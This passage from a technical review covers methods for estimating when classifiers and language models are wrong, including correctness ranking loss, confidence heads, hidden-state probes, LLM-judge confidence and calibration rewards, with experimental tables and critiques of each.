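A low correctness frequency can also mean that the label is wrong. Toneva and colleagues changed 20% of the CIFAR-10 labels at random and found that the most forgotten examples were the relabelled ones. Jiang and colleagues gave random labels to 25% of the training images. Of the quarter of the training set with the lowest correctness frequencies, more than 95% had received random labels. *An automated method of identifying incorrectly labelled images* (2026) uses a similar pattern to find labelling mistakes. It sorts examples into two clusters by how their loss changes over training, because the loss on wrongly labelled images often stays high or fluctuates.

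*Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting* shows that ordinary training records can be much less reliable for this purpose. With 10% wrong labels in CIFAR-10, several of these records separated wrong labels from right ones with AUROCs between 0.58 and 0.90. The paper's own method reached 0.94. It trains the network on one part of the data, then on another, and records which examples from the first part the network forgets. Mislabelled, rare and complex examples can all be hard to learn, but the network forgot the mislabelled ones first, the rare ones only slowly, and the merely complex ones not at all.

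A network should have low confidence on a blurred photograph of a cat and on new photographs like it. But a sharp photograph of a cat with the label "dog" also gets a low frequency, so CRL lowers the network's confidence on it even when the network correctly answers "cat". The network may also lose confidence on new sharp photographs of cats.

CRL seems to work even when a moderate number of labels are wrong. SVHN, a dataset of digits photographed on house numbers, has enough wrong labels that Jiang and colleagues got a more accurate network by removing the lowest-ranked training examples. CRL still reduced AURC on SVHN by 25% to 47%, depending on the network.

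### Results on three image collections

Moon and colleagues trained three architectures (VGG-16, ResNet110 and DenseNet) on each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. They repeated every experiment five times, with 300 epochs per run. They compared CRL with cross-entropy alone and with methods that combine several predictions:

- MC dropout with 50 passes per image.
- A variant of MC dropout that also estimates how noisy each input is.
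- Average early stopping (AES), a method by Geifman and colleagues that averages the confidence of 10 or 30 copies of the network saved at different points in training.

The table shows mean AURC multiplied by 1,000, with MSP as the confidence score for CRL. The fourth column shows the lowest of the values for the two MC dropout methods and AES with 10 copies.

| Dataset and network | Cross-entropy | CRL | Best of the three | AES, 30 copies |
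|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 7.10 | 6.78 | 6.57 | 6.50 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet110 | 9.11 | 6.02 | 5.48 | 5.80 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 5.15 | 4.92 | 5.17 | 4.70 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 77.33 | 71.83 | 72.25 | 68.99 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet110 | 87.24 | 73.59 | 73.26 | 76.69 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 71.75 | 61.77 | 66.92 | 65.22 |
| SVHN, VGG-16 | 5.97 | 4.47 | 4.59 | 4.27 |
| SVHN, ResNet110 | 8.02 | 4.25 | 4.41 | 4.23 |
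| SVHN, DenseNet | 7.70 | 4.47 | 4.50 | 4.29 |

CRL improved on cross-entropy in all nine settings. The paper also says that CRL outperformed the competing methods in seven, but its main table supports only six. The seventh may be ResNet110 on CIFAR-100, where CRL trained with the margin score tied with the best competing method at 73.26.

Some of the six wins are tiny. On SVHN with DenseNet, CRL had 4.47 and AES had 4.50, while each varied by about 0.15 between runs. AES with 30 copies, which is not in the main table, beat CRL in seven of nine settings, but it needs 30 passes per image and CRL needs one. Overall, CRL gets close to methods that need much more computation, while adding almost none itself. These comparisons date from 2020 and do not include later alternatives such as training toward flat minima.

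For DenseNet on CIFAR-100, accuracy rose from 75.39% to 76.82% and AURC fell by 9.98, from 71.75 to 61.77. E-AURC fell by 6.06, from 38.63 to 32.57, so about 40% of the fall in AURC came from the higher accuracy, which lowers the AURC of a perfect ordering. The ranking also improved, since normalised AURC, calculated from these averages, fell from 0.181 to 0.161. But the share of errors accepted at a 95% true positive rate fell only slightly, from 63.3% to 61.8%, with a standard deviation of about 2 points in each case.

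Accuracy did not always rise, and on CIFAR-10 it fell by 0.11 points with ResNet110 and 0.16 points with DenseNet. With negative entropy as the confidence score, CRL improved AURC in all nine settings, but with the margin it was slightly worse than cross-entropy in two.

Calibration also improved, although CRL is not designed to improve it. On CIFAR-100 with DenseNet, ECE fell from 12.67% to 8.59%, still above MC dropout's 5.59%. Moon and colleagues attribute these benefits to regularisation, saying that CRL limits the confidence that cross-entropy would otherwise keep raising. With ResNet110 on CIFAR-100, the confidence ranking under ordinary training got worse once the cross-entropy loss on test images began to rise. With CRL, the ranking kept improving even though that loss rose slightly.

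Because of regularisation, it is also unclear how much the frequencies themselves contribute. A useful control would randomly shuffle the recorded frequencies among the examples and train with the same loss. If most of the gain remained, it would come from lower confidence in general rather than from the ranking of the examples. The comparison includes no method that would settle this.

### Ensembles of networks trained with CRL

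Averaging several networks helps most when they make different errors. Moon and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10, an ensemble of five networks trained with CRL (λ = 1) ranked predictions worse than an ensemble of five ordinary networks. With ResNet110, AURC was 4.58 for the CRL ensemble and 4.01 for the ordinary one, even though a single CRL network was much better than a single ordinary network. On CIFAR-100 and SVHN, the CRL ensembles ranked predictions better than the ordinary ones.

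They infer that strong regularisation makes the networks too similar. This fits the results on forgetting. If mostly the same examples are hard in every run, CRL trains every network to reproduce nearly the same ranking. But they do not report a direct measurement of diversity. Reducing λ to 0.5 made the CRL ensembles better than the ordinary ones in eight of nine settings, all except DenseNet on CIFAR-10. Each comparison involves only one ensemble of each kind, so small differences are weak evidence that either kind is better.

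Users with enough compute to train and run five networks may not need CRL. In all six CIFAR settings, an ensemble of five ordinary networks had a lower AURC than one network trained with CRL. On SVHN, the single CRL network did as well or better.

### Unfamiliar inputs

CRL trains only on examples from the known classes, but it also lowered confidence on some unfamiliar images. Moon and colleagues trained ResNet110 networks on SVHN digits and tested them on photographs of objects from TinyImageNet. With the confidence threshold set to accept 95% of the digits, the ordinary networks accepted 29.65% of the object photographs on average, and the CRL networks accepted 5.89%.

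House numbers look very different from photographs of objects, so this is an easy test. When the networks had trained on CIFAR-10 instead, CRL reduced the share of unfamiliar TinyImageNet images they accepted from 66.09% to 53.17%, which is still more than half.

Purpose-built detectors did much better. A Mahalanobis detector, which measures how far an input lies from the known classes in the network's internal layers, accepted only 0.24% of the object photographs with the ordinary SVHN networks and 0.30% with the CRL networks, so CRL added nothing there. On CIFAR-10, the detector accepted 8.46% without CRL and 9.44% with it. The comparison is not quite even, because Moon and colleagues tuned the detector's settings on validation data but did no such tuning for CRL. Still, the gap is so large that a user mainly worried about unfamiliar inputs should try a dedicated detector first.

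### Learning the order from unlabelled examples

CRL needs a label and a full training history for every example it compares. This was inconvenient in another experiment by Moon and colleagues, which used the network's confidence to choose which images to label next. In each round, they added labels for the 2,000 images with the lowest confidence, then retrained from scratch because the new images had no history. On CIFAR-100, this reached 70.4% accuracy after ten rounds, 0.43 percentage points higher than choosing images with MC dropout.

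Li, Hu and Chen (2023), in *Confidence Estimation Using Unlabeled Data*, replace correctness with training consistency, which needs no labels. Consistency is the share of epoch-to-epoch transitions in which the predicted class stays the same. If a network predicts cat, cat, dog, cat, cat over five epochs, two of the four transitions leave the class unchanged, and consistency is 0.5. The weakness of this measure is that a network can be consistently wrong. If it classifies an image of a cat as "dog" in every epoch, the image has a consistency of 1 and a correctness frequency of 0.

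To check whether this worsens the ranking, Li and colleagues trained a network on 10,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images and ranked its predictions on the other 40,000. Consistency separated correct predictions from errors better than MSP throughout training. Correctness frequency did better still, but computing it requires labels for those 40,000 images.

The method adds two ranking losses to cross-entropy, one that compares correctness frequencies on labelled examples and one that compares consistency on all examples. A network is more consistent on images whose labels it trains on, so the method rescales consistency separately for labelled and unlabelled images in each mini-batch. With 5,000 labels, rescaling the two groups together instead raised AURC from 44.43 to 48.03. A small consistency ranking loss provably keeps the AURC of the confidence score close to that of consistency itself. This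 guarantee covers only the examples on which the loss is computed, and if consistency ranks those examples poorly, the confidence score will too.

The next table compares AURC, again multiplied by 1,000, for different numbers of labelled images.

| Labelled images | Cross-entropy | CRL | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2,500 | 109.78 | 105.92 | 81.50 |
| CIFAR-10, 10,000 | 37.46 | 31.28 | 28.39 |
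| CIFAR-10, 50,000 | 9.11 | 6.02 | 5.83 |
| CIFAR-100, 2,500 | 506.70 | 507.43 | 399.49 |
| CIFAR-100, 10,000 | 214.17 | 196.11 | 168.57 |
| CIFAR-100, 50,000 | 71.75 | 61.77 | 55.40 |

With 2,500 labels on CIFAR-100, CRL was no better than cross-entropy, likely because the network memorised the labelled images. There were only 25 per class and the network trained on each one 2,700 times, so most frequencies were probably close to 1 for most of training.

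The new method reduced AURC by 107 in that setting, but about three quarters of the reduction came from accuracy rising from 29.2% to 36.5%. Results on skin lesions give clearer evidence about the ranking, because all methods outlined the lesions in medical photographs about equally well. With 125 labelled photographs, AURC was 34.36 for cross-entropy, 22.14 for CRL and 14.11 for the new method. With all 2,000 labelled, CRL was slightly better, at 10.17 against 11.18 for the new method.

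### Comparing the confidence of several sources

Some classifiers combine several kinds of input, or modalities, such as the images in a video and its optical flow, which describes the motion between frames. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection*, use this to build a loss that needs no training history. Their network makes one prediction from each modality and one from all of them together. They noticed that when the combined prediction is wrong, its confidence is more often lower than that of at least one single modality. With two modalities, their loss is

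½ [max(0, κ₁ − κ) + max(0, κ₂ − κ)],

where κ is the combined confidence and κ₁ and κ₂ are those of the single modalities. If the combined confidence is 0.60, the video alone gives 0.80 and the motion alone gives 0.50, the loss is ½ × 0.20 = 0.10. Like CRL, it is zero once the confidences are in the required order. But it compares several predictions for the same example rather than one prediction for each of two examples, and it does not take into account whether any of them is right.

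If low combined confidence signals an error, a loss that raises it could make errors harder to detect. Liu and colleagues argue that the network instead learns to lower the confidence of the unreliable modality. The formula allows both outcomes because it pushes the combined confidence up and the single-modality confidence down equally strongly.

Adding this loss improved the ranking on HMDB51, a collection of short videos of human actions, reducing AURC from 29.56 to 24.48 and raising AUROC from 88.28% to 90.32%. The full method also trains on artificial failures, created by swapping parts of the embeddings of the two modalities. This reduced AURC further to 19.97 and raised AUROC to 92.02%.

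In the same experiments, Liu and colleagues tested CRL on video networks that had been pretrained on other data and then trained for 50 epochs with Adam. With video and optical flow, CRL had a lower AURC than cross-entropy on three of four datasets, but a higher one on Kinetics-600 (49.16 against 46.29). On HAC, a smaller dataset, CRL reduced AURC from 42.90 to 36.46, but it also reduced AUROC from 89.27% to 86.53%. When they added sound as a third modality on HAC, AURC was 31.16 with CRL and 20.99 without it. The HAC percentages are consistent with a test set of only 218 clips, so a few errors can change them considerably. Even so, CRL's consistent advantage in the original experiments, where networks trained from scratch for 300 epochs with SGD, may not carry over to short training of a pretrained network.

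## Training a separate estimator of correctness

CRL changes how a classifier trains, so it can also change which predictions are wrong. Another approach is to leave the classifier unchanged and train a second, smaller model to estimate whether each prediction is correct. The classifier's accuracy stays the same, and anyone who can read its internal layers can add the second model later. Confidence scores are also easier to compare, because they are all tested on the same errors.

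### The probability of the true class

Many such estimators follow ConfidNet, which Corbière and colleagues introduced in 2019. The classifier is trained first, and its weights then stay fixed (Singh, Singh and colleagues, *TCPα*, 2026). A small network called the confidence head takes the embedding of an input and outputs a number between 0 and 1. It is trained to minimize the squared difference between this number and a target.

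ConfidNet's target is the true class probability (TCP), which is the softmax probability of the labelled class. Suppose the softmax output is 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. MSP is 0.70 whatever the label is, while TCP is 0.70 if the label is the first class and 0.20 if it is the second. A new input has no label to compute TCP from, so the head has to estimate it from the embedding.

With three classes, the value of TCP sometimes settles whether the prediction is correct:

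- Above 1/2, the prediction is correct. The other two classes share less than 1/2, so neither can have a higher probability.
- Below 1/3, the prediction is wrong. The three probabilities add up to 1, so at least one of the others must be above 1/3.
- Between 1/3 and 1/2, it can be either. With the true class listed first, the outputs 0.40, 0.35, 0.25 and 0.40, 0.55, 0.05 both have a TCP of 0.40, but only the first is a correct prediction.

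For K classes, the ambiguous range runs from 1/K to 1/2, so it widens as classes are added. With 12 classes, it starts at 0.083.

### Removing the overlap between targets

A variant from the ConfidNet work divides TCP by MSP. This gives every correct prediction a target of exactly 1, because the true class is the predicted class. But it also gives narrow errors a target close to 1. If the true class has probability 0.49 and the predicted class has 0.50, the normalised target is 0.98.

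Singh and colleagues add a penalty that applies only to errors. Their target, TCPα, is 1 for a correct prediction and

p / (m + p + α)

for an error, where p is the probability of the true class, m is the MSP and α is a constant of at least 0. The table compares the three targets for α = 1/3, with the true class listed first.

| Softmax output | Prediction | TCP | Normalised TCP | TCPα |
|---|---|---|---|---|
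| 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | correct | 0.70 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.40, 0.35, 0.25 | correct | 0.40 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.49, 0.50, 0.01 | wrong | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.37 |
| 0.40, 0.55, 0.05 | wrong | 0.40 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| 0.10, 0.85, 0.05 | wrong | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.08 |

The target of an error can never reach that of a correct prediction. In an error, p is less than m, and the two add up to at most 1, so p is below 1/2. Replacing m with the smaller p shrinks the denominator, so the target is less than p/(2p + α). This fraction grows with p and equals 1/(2(1 + α)) at p = 1/2, so for any number of classes, all error targets are below 0.5 when α = 0 and below 0.375 when α = 1/3.

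The guarantee covers only the targets, not the scores the head gives to new inputs. The head's only input is the embedding, so the output that minimises its squared error is the average target among inputs with similar embeddings. Suppose the classifier is right on 90% of the inputs in one region, and the average target for its errors there is 0.3. The best output is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.93 for both errors and correct predictions. In a region where the classifier is right 60% of the time, the same calculation gives 0.72. The head can rank the first region above the second, but it can't separate errors from correct predictions within a region.

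### Too few errors to learn from

A confidence head can learn about errors only from examples that the classifier gets wrong, and a large network may misclassify almost none of its training examples. If the classifier gets 50 out of 50,000 wrong, the head trains on 999 correct predictions for each error. The head could then output 1 for every input and have almost no loss, but a constant score can't rank predictions. The classifier makes more errors, and more realistic ones, on labelled examples from outside the training set, but setting those examples aside for the head leaves less data for the classifier.

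Singh and colleagues studied a milder shortage of errors. Their classifier identifies ragas, the melodic frameworks of Indian classical music, in 30-second chunks of concert recordings. The data for training the head contained about eight correct predictions for each error. They filled every mini-batch of 64 with about 44 correct predictions and 20 errors, reusing errors as needed. They also weighted examples according to how many errors their class had.

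| Target | AUROC, ordinary batches | AUROC, balanced batches |
|---|---|---|
| TCP | 0.851 | 0.974 |
| Normalised TCP | 0.817 | 0.927 |
| TCPα | 0.913 | 0.995 |

MSP had an AUROC of 0.836, and MC dropout with 50 passes had 0.847. With the best head, rejecting the least confident 8% of predictions raised the classifier's macro-F1, an accuracy measure that weights all classes equally, from 0.89 to about 0.98.

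Balancing the batches raised TCP's AUROC by 0.123, while then changing the target to TCPα added only 0.021. The proportion of errors has to be moderate, since AUROC fell to about 0.95 both with one error per five correct predictions and with three errors per correct prediction. Because the batches contain more errors than occur in real use, the head's output is no longer a realistic estimate of the target, though it can still rank predictions well.

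The paper attributes part of the gain to the graded targets for errors, since a head trained on plain right-or-wrong labels reached an AUROC of only 0.768. But with α = 5, every error target is below 0.083, which is almost a plain label, and the AUROC was still 0.967. The balanced batches therefore probably matter more than the grading.

An AUROC of 0.995 is remarkably high and calls for caution. If chunks of one concert appear in both the training and the test data, a head can learn which concerts the classifier gets wrong. The comparison with MSP may also be uneven, because the heads and the untrained scores may not share a test set. The false positive rates of the untrained scores are all multiples of 0.25%, as a group of 400 cases would produce, but those of the heads are not.

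The head's performance also depended on the recordings it had trained on. On a second collection, its AUROC was 0.626, well below MSP's 0.806. Tuning the head on 5% of the labelled training samples from that collection raised its AUROC to 0.982.

### Reading failures from the layers of a vision model

An estimator can be much simpler than a neural network if the predictor's internal layers already contain evidence of failure. *Does VGGT Know What It Does Not Know?* (Srinivasan and Nordström, 2026) tested this on VGGT, a network that takes photographs of a scene and predicts its three-dimensional shape and the camera positions. VGGT outputs a confidence for the shape at each pixel but none for the camera positions.

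The data were 903 difficult pairs of photographs in which people had marked matching points. Given the two camera positions, the match for a point in one photograph must lie on a particular line in the other. A prediction of the camera positions counted as a failure if the marked points were typically more than 50 pixels from their lines. VGGT failed on 34.9% of the pairs.

For each pair, they averaged VGGT's internal vectors in a late layer and compressed the result to 128 numbers. They then trained a logistic regression to predict failure from these numbers. A simple classifier trained on the internal vectors of a fixed network is called a probe. They always tested the probe on image categories it had not been trained on.

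| Score | AUROC, all pairs | AUROC, most confident half |
|---|---|---|
| VGGT's confidence in the shape | 0.797 | 0.699 |
| Classifier trained on all of VGGT's outputs | 0.777 | |
| Probe | 0.935 | 0.900 |

The second column covers the half of the pairs on which VGGT was most confident, and VGGT still failed on 12.2% of them. Keeping only the top-ranked half of all pairs gave a failure rate of 12.4% when they were ranked by VGGT's confidence and 3.8% when they were ranked by the probe. The probe also lowered AURC from 0.154 to 0.096, compared with 0.070 for a perfect ranking.

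VGGT's confidence is a weak baseline here because it concerns the shape, not the cameras. The classifier trained on all outputs is a more informative comparison, and it did no better. Image size alone and a probe trained on shuffled labels both predicted failure no better than chance, so an artifact of the data format is an unlikely explanation.

The evidence arises partway through the layers that combine the two photographs. Probes on the layers that process each photograph separately never exceeded an AUROC of 0.652. In the combining layers, AUROC stayed near that level at first, then rose from 0.69 to 0.93 within four layers. A second reconstruction network, π³, had a similar pattern, with an AUROC of 0.917 for the probe and 0.622 for the network's own confidence. Unlike the raga head, the VGGT probe also predicted failures on two other image collections without retraining.

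### Judging a language model's answers singly or in pairs

A language model writes its answer as free text, so there is usually no fixed list of classes and no true class probability for an estimator to predict. The estimator instead trains on answers that a program or another model has marked right or wrong by comparing them with a reference answer.

A pointwise loss is computed for each answer separately. If the estimator outputs q as the probability that an answer is right, the cross-entropy loss is −ln q for a right answer and −ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. The Brier score, another common pointwise loss, is (1 − q)² for a right answer and q² for a wrong one. Both are proper scoring rules, so the expected loss is lowest when q equals the true probability that the answer is right.

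A pairwise loss compares a right answer with a wrong one. The logistic pair loss is

log(1 + exp(−(s_correct − s_wrong))),

where the logarithm is natural and s is a score that can be any number. If the right answer scores 1.2 and the wrong one 0.4, the loss is log(1 + exp(−0.8)) = 0.37. If the scores are the other way round, it is log(1 + exp(0.8)) = 1.17. The next table compares this with the total cross-entropy of the two answers, which uses the sigmoid function q = 1/(1 + exp(−s)) to turn each score into a probability.

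| Right answer's score | Wrong answer's score | Pair loss | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.37 | 1.18 |
| 3.2 | 2.4 | 0.37 | 2.53 |
| 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.17 | 1.98 |
| 2.0 | −2.0 | 0.02 | 0.25 |

Adding 2 to both scores leaves the pair loss unchanged but more than doubles the cross-entropy, because the wrong answer is now given a 0.92 probability of being correct. Cross-entropy penalises bad probabilities as well as bad order, so it is higher in the second row, where the order is right, than in the third, where the order is wrong. The pair loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so it trains their order but not their overall level. The scores therefore need a separate calibration step before anyone can read them as probabilities.

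The logistic pair loss also differs from CRL, which is zero once the gap between two examples' scores is at least as large as the difference in their training records. The logistic loss uses only whether each answer is right or wrong, and it never reaches zero. Its gradient shrinks from 0.69 when the wrong answer scores 0.8 higher to 0.31 when the right answer scores 0.8 higher, and to 0.02 when the right answer scores 4 higher. Training therefore concentrates on pairs that are in the wrong order or nearly tied.

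### Choosing among several answers to one question

Pairwise losses suit best-of-N, a common procedure in which a language model writes several solutions to a problem and an estimator picks one. Li and Zhu (2026), in *HSRM*, built a hidden-state reward model for this purpose. Hidden states are the vectors that a language model computes for each token (a word or part of a word). The estimator takes the last layer's hidden state at the end of each reasoning step, and a small network with about 2 million weights turns this sequence of states into one score. The language model computes these vectors anyway as it writes, so the estimator adds very little computation.

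Each language model wrote 64 solutions per problem to create the training data. Every right solution is paired with every wrong one, so a problem with 40 right and 24 wrong solutions provides 40 × 24 = 960 pairs, and the loss is the average over all of them. Problems with only right or only wrong solutions provide no pairs.

Li and Zhu compared three losses using the same estimator and the same solutions, written by the 1.7-billion-weight version of Qwen3. ListMLE is a ranking loss that requires a complete order, even among solutions that are all correct. AUROC here compares only solutions to the same problem, and accuracy is the share of problems for which the estimator picked a correct solution out of eight.

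| Loss | AUROC, GSM8K | Accuracy, GSM8K | AUROC, MATH-500 | Accuracy, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic pair loss | 0.718 | 85.9% | 0.620 | 66.9% |
| ListMLE | 0.694 | 84.6% | 0.614 | 66.7% |
| Cross-entropy | 0.687 | 83.9% | 0.587 | 66.6% |

On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the pair loss was clearly better than cross-entropy. On the harder MATH-500, its advantage in accuracy was only 0.3 points, less than the 1 to 2 points by which results varied between training runs.

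The hidden states contributed more to performance than the choice of loss did. On GSM8K, an estimator that used the hidden states had an AUROC of 0.714, while one of similar size that used only the text of the solutions had an AUROC of 0.519, close to chance. HSRM also matched or beat a text-based estimator with 55 million weights in 15 of 16 combinations of model and dataset. An estimator with 7 billion weights, trained for mathematics, still outperformed HSRM on the hardest problems.

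HSRM improved only slightly on simple scores that need no training, such as the total log-probability of the solution or its length. It picked correct solutions more often than the best of these scores in 12 of the 16 combinations and less often in two, but its largest advantage was 2.4 percentage points. The comparison favours the simple scores, because Li and Zhu chose the best one for each combination after seeing the results.

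Some models write a long deliberation before their final answer. For a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in this mode, AUROC was 0.672 when the estimator used hidden states from the whole text and 0.884 when it used only those from after the deliberation. Hidden states from the deliberation may reflect a mistake that the model later corrects.

### Ranking predictions across questions

Picking the best answer to a question requires a different ranking from deciding whether to accept an answer. Suppose an estimator scores a right and a wrong answer to an easy question 5 and 4, and a right and a wrong answer to a hard question 1 and 0. It ranks the answers to each question correctly, but it scores the wrong answer to the easy question above the right answer to the hard one. One of the four pairs of a right and a wrong answer is therefore misordered, so AUROC is 0.75, and a threshold of 3 accepts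 one right answer and one wrong one.

HSRM trains only on pairs of answers to the same problem, and adding 10 to every score for one problem doesn't change its loss. Its AUROC within problems is therefore not evidence that a single threshold would work across problems. By contrast, a score that measures only how hard a question is may be useful for abstaining, but it can't choose among answers to the question because it gives them all the same value.

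*Grounded or Guessing?* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026) presents blind-image contrastive ranking (BICR), a method for scoring the confidence of models that answer questions about images. These models sometimes answer from the wording of the question alone, for example by guessing that a banana is yellow. Before the model writes anything, a small probe takes the hidden state at the end of the question and estimates the probability that the answer will be right.

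During training, the researchers also run each question with a completely black image. The loss has three parts: cross-entropy, the Brier score, and a ranking term for questions that the model answered correctly,

max(0, γ − (q_real − q_black)),

where q_real and q_black are the probe's outputs with the real and the black image, and γ is the required gap. If γ is 0.20 and the outputs are 0.80 and 0.75, the term is 0.15. This pair does not consist of a right and a wrong answer. The term teaches the probe to lower its output when the image contributes nothing, and any improvement in ranking right answers above wrong ones is indirect. After training, the probe needs only the real image.

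The probes were trained on 20,000 questions about everyday photographs and tested on 30,514 questions from seven sources, including medical images and financial charts. Averaged over five models, BICR had an AUROC of 0.786 and an ECE of 7.1%, compared with 0.766 and 9.3% for a probe of the same design trained with cross-entropy alone. The gain in AUROC ranged from 0.005 for Gemma-3-27B to 0.03 for Qwen3-VL-8B.

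BICR's ranking and Brier terms together raise AUROC by an estimated gain of about 0.02. Removing the ranking term alone lowered AUROC by 0.033, but the ablation probably kept settings that suited the full loss, which would exaggerate the drop. With the Brier term also removed, AUROC was 0.753, whereas a separately tuned probe with the same cross-entropy loss reached 0.766.

Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, form pairs across questions directly. Their predictor is a language model that judges which of two responses is better, and its judgement counts as correct if it agrees with a human's. The judge sees each case many times, with different sets of example judgements in the prompt, and a small network turns the resulting probabilities into a confidence C. For a case i where the judge agreed with the human and a case j where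 it did not, the loss is

log(1 + exp(−(Cᵢ − Cⱼ − γ)/0.1)).

If the confidences are 0.70 and 0.60, the loss is 0.47 for a margin γ of 0.05 and 1.31 for a margin of 0.20. A larger margin requires a wider gap between the confidences, which may be impossible to achieve when human judgements are noisy.

Jin and colleagues use a theoretical bound to choose the margin γ during training. Under this bound, the probability of misordering a new pair is at most the share of training pairs with a gap below γ, plus a term that grows with the size of the network's weights and shrinks as γ increases. They look for the γ that keeps this sum small. The bound assumes independent pairs, but the experiments draw 5,000 pairs from about 3,000 cases, which means many pairs share a case. It is better to treat the bound as a guide for the design than as a guarantee for these networks.

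| Judge and dataset | Judge's own probability | Fixed ranking loss | Adaptive margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, AlpacaEval | 0.580 | 0.618 | 0.667 |
| Llama3-70B, AlpacaEval | 0.599 | 0.673 | 0.705 |
| Llama3-70B, Chatbot Arena | 0.746 | 0.752 | 0.787 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, HH-RLHF | 0.554 | 0.658 | 0.713 |

The table shows AUROC. Adapting the margin helped in all these cases, though many pairs are still misordered even at the best values. The method also takes a lot of computation. With five simulated annotators and five examples for each, there are 5 × 31 = 155 non-empty sets of examples, and the judge has to run once with each set for every case.

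Jin and colleagues then used the confidence score to choose thresholds on 500 labelled cases, aiming for at least 85% agreement with humans among accepted judgements. The procedure should meet this target in at least 90% of repetitions. They used a cascade of three judges, in which a stronger model takes over when a weaker one abstains. It met the target in 94.8% of repetitions on AlpacaEval and 92.7% on Chatbot Arena, but fell short on TL;DR (79.2%) and HH-RLHF (51.6%). The other scores they tried did worse.

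### Rewarding a model for the confidence it states

A language model can also state its confidence in words or numbers, and reinforcement learning can train it to do so accurately. During this training, the model writes answers, a program gives each one a reward, and answers with high rewards become more likely. This approach loses the main advantage of a separate estimator because it changes the predictor itself, but the model can use everything it has written when it assesses its answer.

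The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A guess costs nothing, and a confident error gets the same reward as a hesitant one. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract the Brier score in their method, RLCR. With a equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q the stated confidence, the reward is

a − (q − a)².

A right answer scores 0.99 at a confidence of 0.9 and 0.75 at a confidence of 0.5. A wrong answer scores −0.81 at 0.9 and −0.25 at 0.5.

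If an answer is right with probability p, the average reward is highest when the stated confidence q equals p, and it is then p − p(1 − p) = p². This grows with p, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its confidence honestly. The reward for correctness is essential because, with the Brier part alone, an honest answer with p = 0.7 would earn −0.21 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 would earn 0. Replacing the Brier score with the logarithmic score causes the same problem even when the reward for correctness is kept. An honest answer with p = 0.5 would then earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while the deliberately wrong answer would still earn 0.

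Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several paragraphs, and separately on mathematics. The separate classifier in the table is a second language model of the same size, trained with cross-entropy to predict whether the ordinary model's answers are correct. Answer probability is the average probability that the ordinary model assigned to the tokens in its answer. Each cell shows AUROC, then ECE.

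| Score | HotpotQA | Mathematics | Other datasets, after HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, usual reward | 0.50, 0.37 | 0.47, 0.26 | 0.50, 0.46 |
| Stated confidence, RLCR | 0.69, 0.03 | 0.67, 0.10 | 0.68, 0.21 |
| Separate classifier | 0.66, 0.07 | 0.78, 0.10 | 0.58, 0.24 |
| Answer probability | 0.72, 0.36 | 0.52, 0.26 | 0.60, 0.42 |

RLCR had little effect on accuracy, which was 62.1% on HotpotQA compared with 63.0% for the usual reward. It greatly improved calibration on HotpotQA, but answer probability, which needs no extra training, still ranked the predictions slightly better than RLCR did. In mathematics, the separate classifier ranked predictions much better than RLCR did. RLCR's advantage in ranking was clearest on datasets that were not used in training.

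Models trained with RLCR write a short analysis of their uncertainty before stating a confidence. Without this analysis, their ECE on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09. Adding the same analysis to the ordinary model lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34, so the reward mattered much more than the analysis.

The Brier reward is pointwise, and it has a pairwise counterpart. Cui, Yang and Zhu (2026), in *Ranking-Aware Calibration for Reliable Multimodal Reinforcement Learning*, use the fact that this kind of training already produces several answers to each question, eight in their case. For every right and wrong answer to the same question, they subtract a penalty from the reward,

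max(0, 0.05 − (c_right − c_wrong)),

where c is the stated confidence. If the right answer has a confidence of 0.80 and the wrong one 0.78, the penalty is 0.03. A second penalty applies when the model is not sufficiently less confident on a degraded copy of an image than on the clean one.

They tested three models on multiple-choice questions about clean and degraded images. Each cell shows accuracy and then ECE.

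| Model | Usual reward | With ranking penalty | With image penalty | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL-3.5-8B | 43.8%, 0.359 | 55.7%, 0.336 | 52.0%, 0.358 | 54.4%, 0.311 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 51.4%, 0.329 | 54.4%, 0.340 | 50.8%, 0.305 | 58.0%, 0.294 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 62.6%, 0.330 | 65.6%, 0.340 | 62.0%, 0.305 | 63.4%, 0.284 |

The ranking penalty alone raised accuracy on all three models but made calibration slightly worse on both Qwen models. Combining the penalties gave the best calibration, although an ECE near 0.3 is still poor. The main results do not include AUROC, so they don't show whether the ranking penalty improved the ranking.

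On both Qwen models, the ranking penalty raised accuracy by exactly 3.0 points and ECE by exactly 0.010 at each of the three levels of image damage. Results from separately trained models would rarely match so closely, so these figures need replication.

### New questions and retrained models

Estimators often do worse on questions unlike those they trained on. In *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) collected 347,496 answers with written reasoning from six models. They trained more than ten kinds of estimator on ten datasets and tested them on six others, which covered medicine, law, finance, mathematics and general reasoning. An estimator that uses the text of the reasoning had the best average AUROC, 0.672, and a different one that uses the structure of the reasoning had the best ECE, 0.148. More complex designs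 did not reliably beat simple ones.

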